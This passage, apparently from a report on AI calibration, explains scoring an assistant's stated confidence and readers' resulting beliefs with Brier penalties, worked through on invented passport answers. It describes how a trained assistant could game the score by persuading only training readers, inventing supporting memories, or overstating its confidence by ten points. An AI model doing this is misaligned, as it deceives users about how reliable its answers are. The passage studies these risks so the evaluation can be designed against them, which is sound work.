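The ordinary app matters in step 2 because a special format can distort the results. Damani and colleagues trained one model on mathematics. When asked about other subjects, it often worked out the right answer but then wrote a seemingly random number in the answer field. A short warning in the prompt raised its accuracy on those subjects from 43.8% to 49.8%.

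The weights of the penalties also matter. Subtracting the full penalty for both the stated number and the reader's belief would have the same effect as doubling the Brier penalty, so the assistant could gain by answering wrongly on purpose. Giving each penalty a weight of one half avoids this:

score = correct − ½(q − correct)² − ½(r − correct)²

If the stated number and the reader's belief both equal the true chance p, the average score is again p².

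The penalty should apply to each reader's estimate separately, not to the average estimate. Suppose an answer is vague and wrong, and one reader takes it as 50% likely to be right and another as 100%. Averaging their estimates first gives 75% and a penalty of 0.56, while averaging their separate penalties gives 0.63. The difference is the added penalty for ambiguity. Yeh and colleagues' measure, by contrast, can reward ambiguity.

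### Four invented answers

Suppose an assistant gives four answers about passports. The answers and figures are invented, and for simplicity, all readers of the same version give the same estimate.

| Invented answer | Stated confidence | Right? | Readers of the original | Readers of the cautious version | Readers of the assured version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A standard renewal takes three weeks | 90% | yes | 95% | 90% | 95% |
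| The photo must be less than six months old | 80% | yes | 90% | 80% | 95% |
| The office refunds the express fee if the passport is late | 60% | no | 85% | 60% | 90% |
| The office opens on Saturdays | 40% | no | 65% | 45% | 75% |

The assistant is right half the time but states 67.5% confidence on average, so its numbers are about 18 points too high. Readers of the original answers put the chance that they were right at 84% on average, which is 34 points too high. About half of that error comes from the assistant's numbers and the rest from its wording.

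The average Brier penalty is 0.14 for the stated numbers and 0.29 for the readers of the original. The total score is therefore 0.5 − 0.07 − 0.14, or about 0.28 after rounding. The cautious version would score 0.35 and the assured one 0.26. The original is closer to the assured version, so the developer should change the tone as well as lower the numbers.

The discrimination score would not show any of this. Both right answers have higher stated confidence than both wrong ones, and readers of the original rank them the same way, so both scores are 100%. A real evaluation would need hundreds of answers. With 500 answers, three versions of each and ten readers per version, it would take 15,000 judgments. It would cost less to use people for a sample and language models for the rest, after checking that the models' estimates match people's.

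### Where the evaluation could fail

An assistant trained on this score might learn to persuade only the readers used in training. Band and colleagues limited this by penalizing their model for moving too far from its starting point. An evaluator should also test the assistant with different readers.

Invented evidence is a harder problem. If the assistant's answer is correct, a made-up memory of reading about the topic at school makes readers believe the answer more, which improves the score. The evaluator therefore has to check the supporting details as well as the main claim, and count an answer as wrong if an important detail is false.

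The reader penalty can also reward dishonest numbers if readers don't believe the stated confidence. Suppose readers always believe an answer 20 points less than the assistant's stated confidence. One half of the penalty then favors the honest number and the other favors a number 20 points higher, so the assistant gets its best average score by overstating its confidence by 10 points. It would say "80%" when the true chance is 70%, and readers would believe 60%. The combined score is proper only if readers' beliefs match the number when it is honest. It is safer to score the stated numbers alone, then use readers to choose between different wordings around the same number. If readers still doubt an honest 70%, the assistant can explain its evidence but shouldn't inflate the number.

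Readers in a test may also differ from real users. The people in Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' test treated the answers as a trivia game, and Poelitz and colleagues' participants judged recordings and could not ask the AI anything. Real users have something at stake and some knowledge of the subject. They are also used to a certain level of accuracy from their assistant, so a test in which half the answers are wrong could make readers more suspicious than users are. The evaluator should recruit people who ask such questions, in each language the assistant supports, and use answers with a realistic share of errors. Paying readers by the Brier score would give them a reason to report what they believe.

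The evaluation also needs adjusting for questions with several right answers. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR so that a model gives several answers, each with its own confidence. For a patient with a fever who is coughing up blood, the model might give tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average Brier penalty.

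On a set of medical cases, this model averaged 0.77 correct diagnoses per set of three answers, compared with 0.65 for three separate attempts by a model trained with ordinary RLCR. But its first answer was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the other model. A doctor who wants a list of possibilities might prefer this model, but a user who reads only the first suggestion would be worse off with it.

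If the information needed for an answer is missing, the evaluator has to decide beforehand what counts as a correct response. An assistant could say "there isn't enough information" with 100% confidence, or give its best guess with 5% confidence. Both are honest, and Tan and colleagues leave open which one training should encourage. For lay users, saying that there isn't enough information is probably clearer, as long as the evaluator penalizes that response when the information was available.

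Evaluators can't compute a Brier score for opinions and other claims that are never resolved as true or false, but they can still learn something from the tone-swap test. If readers give a claim a 50% chance of being true when it is written in a cautious tone and 85% when the tone is assured, evaluators know that the wording strongly affects what readers believe, but not which belief is closer to the truth.
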